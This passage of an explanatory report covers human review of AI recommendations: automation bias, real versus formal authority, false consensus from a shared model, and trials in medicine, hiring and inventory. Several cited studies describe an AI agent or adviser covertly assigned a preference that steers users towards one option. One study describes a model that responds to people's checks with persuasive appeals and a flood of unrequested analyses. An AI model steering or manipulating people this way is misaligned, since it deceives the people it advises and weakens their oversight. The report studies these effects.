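Afterwards, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None of them suspected that the agent had been assigned a preference.

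The 15% figure is less damning than it looks. Someone asked why she compared changes over time will normally give a statistical reason, and she might also leave out a human colleague who suggested the method. She may also repeat an argument because it persuaded her. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't separate analysts who were persuaded from those who just went along. Either way, an organisation that uses such written justifications to judge how much a tool influenced a decision will get the wrong answer.

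In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers think many analysts had no opinion yet. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent could influence analysts without misleading them. According to the researchers, quoted by KIberblick, its influence lay in "making the case for only one option", and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

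The trial has several limits. Its agent had instructions to take a side, unlike an ordinary agent. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. A cooperative's own economist would probably have had firmer views on whether to measure yield by land or by cost. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience in analysis, so the word "experts" in the paper's title overstates the experience of some of them. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limits do not make a 72-point effect likely to be chance, but the effect could be much smaller for people who know their business well.

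### Formal and real authority

Long before language models, economists distinguished the right to make a decision from effective control over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the first formal authority and the second real authority. The person with formal authority often lacks real authority, which depends on who has the information. A department head may sign every hiring decision, but if only her deputy has read the applications, the deputy mostly chooses who gets hired.

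Aghion and Tirole analyse several factors that affect a subordinate's real authority, including overload, urgency, lenient rules and the subordinate's reputation. Most of them apply easily to decision tools. Suppose the buyer has thirty orders to approve in a day and time to investigate six. She has formal authority over all thirty, but real authority over six at most. If an earlier deadline leaves her time to investigate only three, the tool gains real authority over three more orders, although nobody has changed its permissions. A good track record also increases the tool's real authority.

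The theory also explains why an organisation might accept this. Giving a subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. The comparison with software is imperfect, because a language model doesn't work harder when it has more authority. The organisation mostly gains speed from a tool.

The management scholar Nicolai Foss applied the distinction to AI agents in a November 2026 essay. *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026) connects the essay to a workshop Heil ran on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The participants checked that an answer had sources, but not whether anyone had updated those sources in 2026, and nobody had. They used their right to check, but only on the material the assistant had shown them.

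Putting a human in the loop gives her the formal authority to say no, without ensuring that she knows enough to have a reason to. To have real authority over the choice between Birch and Calder, the buyer needs some information from outside the tool, which she could get by phoning another of Birch's customers.

### Several departments using one model

An agent with no assigned preferences also favors some options. KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran a simulation with such an agent, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The five decisions had two options each, so an agent choosing at random would produce any given one of the 32 combinations in about 3% of runs. The result suggests that many analysts using this agent on the same problem would get the same recommendations, though it doesn't show how hard an unmodified agent would argue for them.

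This matters when an organisation treats agreement as evidence. Suppose purchasing, production and finance each write a memo on whether to choose Birch or Calder, and all three recommend Birch. The managing director may take this as a sign that the case for Birch is strong. If each department decided independently and was equally likely to choose either supplier, all three would agree only a quarter of the time. If all three ask the same tool and each follows its preference 86% of the time, as the analysts did, they will agree 64% of the time (0.86³ + 0.14³), even though they know no more about Birch than before.

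Agreement among departments is weaker evidence when they all repeat the same model's answer. If three departments each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right in 51.2% of cases and all wrong in 0.8%. Their unanimous answers are therefore right more than 98% of the time. If all three instead pass on the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time, their unanimous answer is right only 80% of the time. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus among teams that share a model, and fear that it could also weaken the independence of AI safety research.

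Language models don't have to produce uniform advice, however. Teams of human researchers who analyse the same data often reach conflicting conclusions, and Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, reproduced this variety cheaply with AI analysts that each carried out a complete analysis alone. An organisation could therefore deliberately use models to test how far a conclusion depends on the method, but three departments using the same assistant with the same settings are not running that test. Using models from different companies should help, although the six models in Sánchez's financial test tended to fail on the same questions.

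Departments with different views may also get similar analyses. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research* (2026) starts from a study in which many teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis had found that the researchers' beliefs about this question were a major reason their estimates differed. When two coding agents received a prompt stating an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. This is welcome if the belief is a prejudice, but less so if a production manager's doubts about Birch come from years of dealing with hauliers and she expects the analysis to take them into account.

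The result seems to conflict with the experiments by Gema and colleagues, in which models often adopted the user's preference. The user's opinion may have less influence when a model estimates an effect from data than when it answers a question about how to vote. It would be risky to assume that an agent always resists or always adopts its user's views.

### Whether following the agent is reasonable

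The analysts in Anthropic's trial can fairly reply that they were following good advice. IT之家 reports that the researchers found serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without the agent and 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product helps, and people were not randomly assigned to work without the agent, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort. Still, those differences are unlikely to explain all of the 49-point gap. An analyst who knows that the agent writes better code than she does has good reason to accept a defensible method when the agent argues for it honestly.

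This reply works well for technical choices. An agent's ordinary preferences aren't random, and if training has taught it to prefer the comparison method that most statisticians would use, following it may improve the analysis. The reply works less well for choosing how to weight the farms. Whether the cooperative should care more about the average farm or about total output depends on what its members want, and statistical skill doesn't help with that. The board should make that choice, but it can't if the agent suggests a weighting, the analyst accepts it, and the report presents the result as the effect of the service.

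Human advisers also steer decisions, and people don't notice that either. In an experiment described by The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, but the listed price influenced their valuations as much as it influenced those of undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. Anthropic's trial had no group with a human adviser, so it cannot show that an AI agent steers people more than a confident colleague would. Physicians in the earlier study followed wrong advice about equally whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert, which suggests that the difference may be small for any single decision.

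More importantly, a tool can influence more decisions than a human adviser, and its preference is easier to change. Someone can add a line to its hidden instructions and affect every buyer who uses it the same afternoon, whereas a purchasing consultant who favours one supplier affects only the clients she meets, who can ask who pays her. In the trial, such instructions were enough to redirect most of the choices.

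Asking people whether they are satisfied with the advice is unlikely to expose the problem. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. Some consulted an AI adviser that secretly promoted a worse option, for instance when choosing a fitness tracker. Unlike the agent in Anthropic's trial, this adviser was working against the user, and each choice had a best answer. It still shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios. In those scenarios, 86.8% of participants called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. A company that surveyed its buyers about such a tool would probably conclude that it was working well.

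## Whether a person with the tool decides better than either alone

A buyer who follows the tool too readily may still choose better suppliers than she did without it. Suppose she picks the best supplier for 70% of orders alone, the tool's first choice is best for 90%, and the two together get 85% right. Researchers call this improvement over her own decisions augmentation. But the company would do even better if it ordered from the tool's first choice without asking her. Synergy would require the pair to beat the better of the two alone, which here means getting more than 90% right.

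If a buyer will sign the orders in any case and the company is only deciding whether to adopt the tool, it needs to know whether she decides better with the tool than alone (augmentation). A company that defends her review as a safeguard against the tool's mistakes needs to know how well the tool would do without her, which most experiments don't measure.

### The average across 420 papers

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the largest summary of the evidence, a meta-analysis of experiments in which people worked with generative AI. It pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. An effect size here is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve,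 that would lift an average person above about 70% of those working alone.

Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, allowed a comparison with the AI working alone. In these, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person and the AI (interval −0.52 to −0.18). On average, then, the combination did better than the person alone (augmentation) but not better than both the person and the AI (synergy).

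The benchmark is slightly unfair to the pair because the researchers choose the better of the person alone and the AI alone after seeing the results, so luck can raise the score the pair has to beat. If the person and the AI are equally good and each average comes from 50 results, the higher average will exceed their true level by about 0.08 standard deviations. This is too small to explain a loss of 0.35. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to 0.20, which was still statistically significant.

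The results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average predicts how a particular tool will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features associated with better results. People gained most from AI when the AI alone was stronger than the person alone, which happened mainly in decision tasks. Both augmentation and synergy were greater when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Augmentation was also greater when the AI explained its answers, and smaller among crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay. These findings are tentative because the researchers tested the features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. For example, experiments that divided the work may also have recruited more skilled people.

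The finding on explanations is compatible with the earlier evidence that citations led physicians to accept wrong answers. If the tool is usually right, explanations that lead people to accept more of its answers, right or wrong, will raise their average score even as they catch fewer of its errors.

AI models did almost all the work of the meta-analysis. GPT-6.1 Sol screened the titles and abstracts of 15,495 records and kept 2,403. GPT-6 Astra then read the papers, accepted 420 and extracted the numbers. Claude Fable 5.1, from a different company, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. That is reassuring, but a check of 30 papers could well find no errors even if one paper in twenty contained one. The researchers also checked 30 papers at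 each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check.

Publication bias is a bigger concern for the 0.53 figure than for synergy. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. The test that showed this pattern found no significant sign of it for synergy.

An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, published in 2024, found a similar pattern in 370 effect sizes, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the person or the AI alone. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cautioned that most of those experiments predated leading language models and often used simple classifiers, so the result might not apply to current systems. The new analysis found the same pattern, although it covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies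 with the old one. It is still limited by the time peer review takes, which means many of its experiments must have used models weaker than today's. A stronger model should raise both the pair's score and the score the pair has to beat.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4's solo runs, while the physicians wrote their own, so part of GPT-4's lead may reflect skill at prompting. Someone had also already examined each patient and written up the findings, which GPT-4 could not have done. The trial therefore shows that these physicians made poor use of the model on written cases,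 but not that the model could replace them in a clinic.

### When a reviewer improves on the tool

For a decision with two options, such as whether to cancel a card, the reliance rates are enough to work out whether a reviewer helps. Let *a* be the share of the tool's recommendations that are right, *u* the under-reliance rate and *o* the over-reliance rate. The pair can reach the right answer in two ways:

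- The tool is right and the reviewer accepts its recommendation. This happens in a share a(1 − u) of cases.
- The tool is wrong and the reviewer rejects its recommendation. With only two options, the one she switches to must be right. This happens in a share (1 − a)(1 − o) of cases.

So

joint accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

Take a fairly good reviewer who rejects only 5% of right recommendations but accepts 60% of wrong ones. This is how she would do over 2,000 decisions with tools of different accuracy:

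| Tool alone | Tool errors she corrects | Right answers she overturns | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 of 400 | 80 of 1,600 | 84% |
| 90% | 80 of 200 | 90 of 1,800 | 89.5% |
| 95% | 40 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 92.25% |
| 99% | 8 of 20 | 99 of 1,980 | 94.45% |

She is equally careful in every row. She improves the 80% tool, but she makes the 95% tool worse, because it leaves her few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. She helps only when she corrects more than she spoils:

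(1 − a)(1 − o) > a × u

which is the same as

a < (1 − o) / (1 − o + u)

The limit for this reviewer is 0.40 / 0.45, or about 89%. If the tool were right 99% of the time and she still caught 40% of its errors, she would have to reject fewer than 8 of its 1,980 correct recommendations, or about one in 250, to improve on it.

The mammography experiment with planted errors gives real rates for this formula. The very experienced radiologists were correct 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. If 70% of the suggestions were right, as in the later part of that experiment, these radiologists would be correct 71.3% of the time, barely better than the suggestions alone. If more than about 72% were right, they would do worse than the suggestions alone. The inexperienced radiologists would already do worse at 70%, with 61.7% correct.

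The reviewer's job is harder with more than two options, because she can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose a wrong option. If she picks the right alternative only half the time, the gain from her corrections halves, and the reviewer in the table adds nothing even to the 80% tool.

Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. With the 95% tool, the reviewer corrects 40 errors and introduces 95. She would still be worth having if the errors she corrects cost, on average, more than 2.4 times as much as the ones she introduces. That's quite possible in lending, where a large loan to a fraudster can cost far more than turning away one good customer.

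The tool's accuracy also varies by type of case. A tool that is right 95% of the time overall may be right about new suppliers only 80% of the time. The same buyer would then improve the tool's choices among new suppliers and make its other choices worse.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way whatever the tool's accuracy, which is unlikely. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited capacity who can put effort into making each project succeed, or do less on each and take on more projects. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves the total result. If she overrates it, she cuts her own effort too far, and over some range a better AI makes the total worse. If she underrates it, the total still improves, but slowly.

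Something similar can happen with the reviewer in the table. Suppose an update raises the tool's accuracy from 80% to 85%, and she hears that it is now excellent. She then rejects only 3% of its correct recommendations but accepts 95% of the wrong ones. Joint accuracy falls from 84% to 83.2%, even though the tool has improved.

Qi and Wang's result is mathematical and doesn't show how often firms end up in that range. People do misjudge these tools, however. Qi and Wang cite an experiment by the research group METR in which experienced programmers believed that AI had saved them time, when in fact they took 19% longer with it. (The programmers used tools from early 2025, so the size of the slowdown is probably out of date.)

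### What happened to patients in the AI Consult trial

Agweyu and colleagues tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult, the tool that checks Kenyan clinicians' notes as they type. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know whether the clinician had used the tool judged each case.

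Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But when the analysis allowed for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the difference could be due to chance.

Crude rates and adjusted ratios can point in opposite directions when the two groups have different mixes of patients. Take two invented clinics, one of which treats sicker people:

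| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk clinic | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Low-risk clinic | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but looks worse overall, because most patients treated with it came from the high-risk clinic. An adjusted analysis compares patients within each clinic and then combines the results.

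In the Kenyan trial, the mix of clinics differed greatly between the two groups because Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients, and each clinic had only a few clinicians. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group but 9% of the others, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. This imbalance probably explains the reversal, though Agweyu and colleagues don't discuss it, and a few busy clinicians with unusual patients could have had the same effect. The trial's estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

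The adjusted figure is the better guide. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that only comments on notes. It could easily have missed a benefit of five per 1,000. A benefit of that size would be well worth having, since the model would cost about $8 per failure prevented, excluding staff and software.

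The evidence for better notes was clearer. In a sample of 2,000 visits, clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). But they could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Correct antibiotic use did not differ significantly, nor did the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition.

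The clinicians' response to the tool may help explain the weak effect on patients. The expert panel rated 918 of 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and only 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, which leaves at least 723 of the 918 sound alerts that they did not fully follow. Partly following advice can be sensible when the clinician knows something that isn't in the record, but the panel judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

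The larger problem in this trial was that clinicians did not take sound advice, whereas people in the experiments with planted errors accepted too much. How well the tool would have done alone cannot be judged from the alerts, and the trial had no tool-only group because software cannot examine a child. The trial therefore tested whether clinicians do better with the tool than without it (augmentation), but not whether the two together do better than either alone (synergy).

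Older kinds of AI have had similar trouble helping patients. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed ten studies of non-generative tools in real use. Some of the tools improved detection or treatment decisions, but only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies, none of which reported how often clinicians agreed with, overrode or relied on the AI. Without those figures, a disappointing result could mean that the advice was poor or that clinicians ignored good advice, and the two problems need different remedies.

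### Consultants and entrepreneurs

The best-known business experiment is Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study of GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, first published in 2023. *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Business Data Solutions, 2026) reports that, on 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

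The researchers had designed another task that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong, a business case that required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. The difference shows how much accuracy suffers when the tool fails, not how often it fails. A current model might well solve the same case, but the lasting problem is that the consultants could not easily tell whether a task was one the tool handled well or one it tended to get wrong.

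MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that in a later study of consultants, when people tried to check the model's answers by challenging them, it responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes with a flood of analyses they hadn't asked for. MIT Sloan quotes one of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, as concluding that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That goes too far, because it assumes that people check a model only by arguing with it. A buyer can also check the price in the appendix to Birch's contract, which the model's replies can't change. The study is still a good reason not to count asking the model whether it is sure as a review.

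In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI advice helps people run their own businesses, whereas both earlier studies set tasks for the consultants. They gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, chosen at random, access to an assistant built on GPT-4, then measured revenues and profits. The published version reports no significant effect on average. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have done over 15% better.

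The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which advice they followed. In a later article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, Otis and colleagues argue that the weaker entrepreneurs lacked the judgement to filter out generic or misleading suggestions. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not vary anyone's judgement, and a struggling business may also have less money to carry out good advice.

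Among the consultants, by contrast, weaker performers gained most on the tasks that suited GPT-4, with scores rising by 43%, compared with 17% for stronger performers. The two experiments may differ because AI helps weaker performers when it can supply the finished work, such as a product pitch, but not when they have to choose between ten plausible suggestions. Someone approving a recommendation is in a position closer to that of the entrepreneurs.

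### Forecasts and stock orders

Forecasts can be checked against what later happens. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of Nvidia, the chip maker. Some then consulted ChatGPT and others talked to colleagues. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Discussion with colleagues made forecasts more cautious and more accurate. But the experiment used only one share, and the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if its price had risen further. The increase in confidence is the more worrying result because it did not depend on the later price.

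Even an accurate forecast may not improve the business. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a study of a bakery retailer in which AI support made next-day sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but lowered total sales. One likely reason is that a shop that bakes close to expected demand throws less away but runs out more often. Whether this is an improvement depends on the profit from selling a loaf and the cost of throwing one away, which measures of forecast error don't include.

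The clearest business case of synergy comes from managing stock. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants in a classroom experiment play a game in which they ordered stock of real products over many periods. Too little stock lost sales, and too much cost money to store. Each participant played three rounds, with a different kind of support in each. These are the average scores, based on profit:

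| Who decided | Support | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | None | 0.376 |
| Person | Formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model | Formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person | Language model's recommendation and reasoning, based on the formula | 0.534 |
| Language model | Formula's recommendation, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who saw the language model's recommendation and made the final decision did better than both the model alone and people who had only the formula. On average, they outperformed whichever of the two did better in each game by about 10%. The people without the model were not strictly deciding alone, since they had the formula's advice, but they are a sensible baseline because many companies already manage stock this way.

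People using an AI can score higher on average than either the people or the AI alone, even if no pair beats its better member. Suppose the AI scores 70, half the people score 60 alone and the other half score 80. If the weaker people copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the pairs average 75, while the AI and the people alone each average 70. An organisation would still benefit from the extra points, but it could get them by finding out which people outperform the AI.

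Baek and colleagues could not test this directly, because nobody played the same game both with and without the model. Instead they compared whole distributions. Let F(t) be the share of people whose benchmark, the higher of their own solo score and the AI's, is at most t, and let G(t) be the share of people with AI who score at most t. If 80% of benchmarks are at most 50 points, but only 30% of people with AI score that low, then at least half of the people must have exceeded their own benchmark. In general,

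share who benefit ≥ the largest value of F(t) − G(t)

This gave a minimum of 30% to 60% in the three games. However, people's average advantage over their benchmarks was clearly positive in only one game, and slightly negative in another.

The participants' orders suggest how they helped. In one game, some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way and ordered too little. The language model sometimes missed the lost shipments, and people raised the order. People also noticed changes in demand and seasonal effects, which the model is good at noticing too. So a person could help without having a skill the model lacked, as long as the two missed different things.

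A looser role, with the human over the loop, worked less well. When people could only offer guidance every four periods, the score was slightly below that of the model alone. Baek and colleagues suggest that more frequent or more structured guidance might narrow the gap.

Two older findings also suggest that people help most when they have something specific to add. Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies in which small adjustments to a computer's forecasts tended to reduce accuracy and large ones tended to improve it. A planner who makes a large change probably has specific information, such as news of a promotion, while a small change may just be tinkering. Qi and Wang cite work on demand planning by Brau and colleagues, in which a well-designed process combining planners with machine learning beat both machine learning alone and the usual practice of letting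 planners adjust its output.

### Hiring and court files

In hiring, AI can add information as well as another opinion. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, studied a system that interviews applicants for technical jobs and reports on their skills. In their first experiment, 1,108 applicants completed the interview. Recruiters who saw the reports shortlisted candidates from one randomly chosen half, and recruiters who saw only the CVs and an automated CV score shortlisted candidates from the other. A hiring manager who did not know which group a candidate came from then interviewed everyone on the shortlists. Of the candidates chosen with the reports, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others.

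The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a standard error of 8.5, so it is barely statistically significant. A second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one job, found a difference of 20 points, but its standard error was 11.8, so it is not statistically significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the system, and passing an interview doesn't show that someone will do the job well. Still, the explanation is plausible. About a fifth of the candidates who completed the AI interview in the second experiment listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. A recruiter can't discover that from a CV and has no time to interview a thousand people. The burden falls on applicants, since the interview takes 30 to 40 minutes and three-quarters of those invited did not complete it.

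*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports on a larger field experiment, in which Jabarian and Henkel compared AI and human interviewers across 53,660 applications and followed candidates into the job. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and more of them staying in the short term. Both hiring studies show that AI helped recruiters, but neither let the AI choose candidates by itself, so they don't show whether recruiters with AI choose better than AI alone. They are also weak evidence about lending, where the decision depends more on financial records than on an interview.

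The best example from public administration concerns default judgments, which courts can issue against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. Someone has to check that the creditor's papers support the claim, because the debtor isn't there to object. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an assistant for this work in debt-collection cases. Reviewers who had the assistant were faster and more accurate. It highlights relevant passages and cites its sources, so a reviewer can go straight to the document.

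An earlier experiment described in the same paper suggests that this feature matters. Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to analyse, some with AI highlighting and some with AI summaries. Highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality, perhaps because students still have to read the complaint to check a summary.

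## Designs meant to keep the reviewer's judgement independent

The law students worked faster when the model highlighted passages than when it summarised the same complaints. An organisation can therefore get more from the same model by presenting its output differently. It could hide the recommendation until the buyer has made her own choice, add a warning colour or an explanation, or send her only the orders where her judgement is likely to help.

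### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Cognitive forcing designs make people think for themselves before they accept advice. In the most common version, the reviewer gives her own answer first. The buyer would read the quotes and choose a supplier before seeing that the tool recommends Ardent. This should weaken anchoring, because she compares the recommendation with a choice she already has reasons for.

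Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tried this with a tool that gradually broke down. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from a supposed AI system. Half saw the advice before they heard the recording. The others listened and answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

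All the participants had read that the system was 96% accurate. In fact, the researchers had edited its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Those who answered before seeing the advice gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the start, so the sounds had not become harder. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants (six people) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed.

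In the last block, the group that answered first got 52% right and the group that saw the advice first got 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The 12.5-point gap could be due to chance, because its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 7 points. Over all 40 sounds, the two groups did not differ significantly. The experiment is good evidence that answering first failed to protect these participants, but weak evidence that it harmed them.

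Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves rather than the system. In the group that answered first, confidence in their unaided answers fell as the advice got worse, although the accuracy of those answers did not. Such doubt can be reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone and believes the 96% figure for the system. When she and the system disagree, one of them must be right, and the odds favour the system by 0.96 × 0.25 to 0.04 × 0.75, or eight to one, so she should change her answer. Answering first gives her an independent opinion, but it doesn't show her that the 96% figure is wrong.

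Other experiments have found a clear benefit. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), 240 trainee teachers in China read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. GPT-4 drafted advice for the scenarios, and Yan edited it so that half was sound and half contained one plausible error. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished her work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random, on the grounds that her silence showed a lack of engagement.

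When the advice was misleading, trainees who answered before seeing it got both the plan and the reason right 54% of the time, compared with 37% for those who saw the advice first. When the advice was sound, the figures were 65% and 66%. In these results, answering first raises accuracy by about 16 points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by one point when it is right, so it improves accuracy overall unless the tool is right more than about 94% of the time. That threshold is very uncertain, because the one-point loss could easily be zero or several points.

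The 96% figure may explain why the heart-sound participants gave up their own answers more readily. Another possible explanation is that Yan's trainees had to choose a reason, which gave them an argument to compare with the advice, while a doctor listening to a heart sound may have only an impression of it. Neither experiment tested these explanations.

Earlier results were also mixed. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 online workers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photos of meals, with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, they followed it 48% of the time with cognitive forcing and 64% with ordinary explanations. People without any AI did best on those items. Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing and with explanations (57% and 56%), so forcing must have made people reject some good advice too.

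*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found that people judging mock criminal cases were more accurate if they gave a verdict before seeing an AI's wrong assessment. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on assessing the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias. The failure was clearest among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Chappidi and colleagues also note that forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

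### When the model sees the reviewer's answer

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Seventy American physicians diagnosed written cases either before or after seeing the model's analysis. Both groups could then see a table of where they and the model agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

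Physicians who saw the AI's output first averaged 85%. Those who worked on their own first averaged 75% before seeing the AI's output and 82% afterward. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

These are the accuracy figures from three of the experiments that compared the order of person and AI:

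| Task | Advice | Saw advice first | Answered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last ten | Always wrong | 65% | 52% |
| Classroom scenarios | Misleading | 37% | 54% |
| Classroom scenarios | Sound | 66% | 65% |
| Written medical cases | No planted errors | 85% | 82% |

Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so physicians had more to gain from following its advice than from resisting it. Their trial is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong. It used the same cases as the 2023 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 barely helped physicians. The table of agreements and disagreements may explain why GPT-4 helped more in Everett's trial, but the physicians in that trial also had more experience with generative AI.

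The trial also showed that the model can anchor on the person's answer. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the tool along with the case. In 48% of a sample of these cases, the model's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's diagnoses. When the AI went first, this happened in 3% of cases. Telling the model to disregard the physician's answer did not reliably prevent the problem. A company that wants two independent opinions should therefore run the model without giving it the buyer's choice, and hide the result from her until she has chosen.

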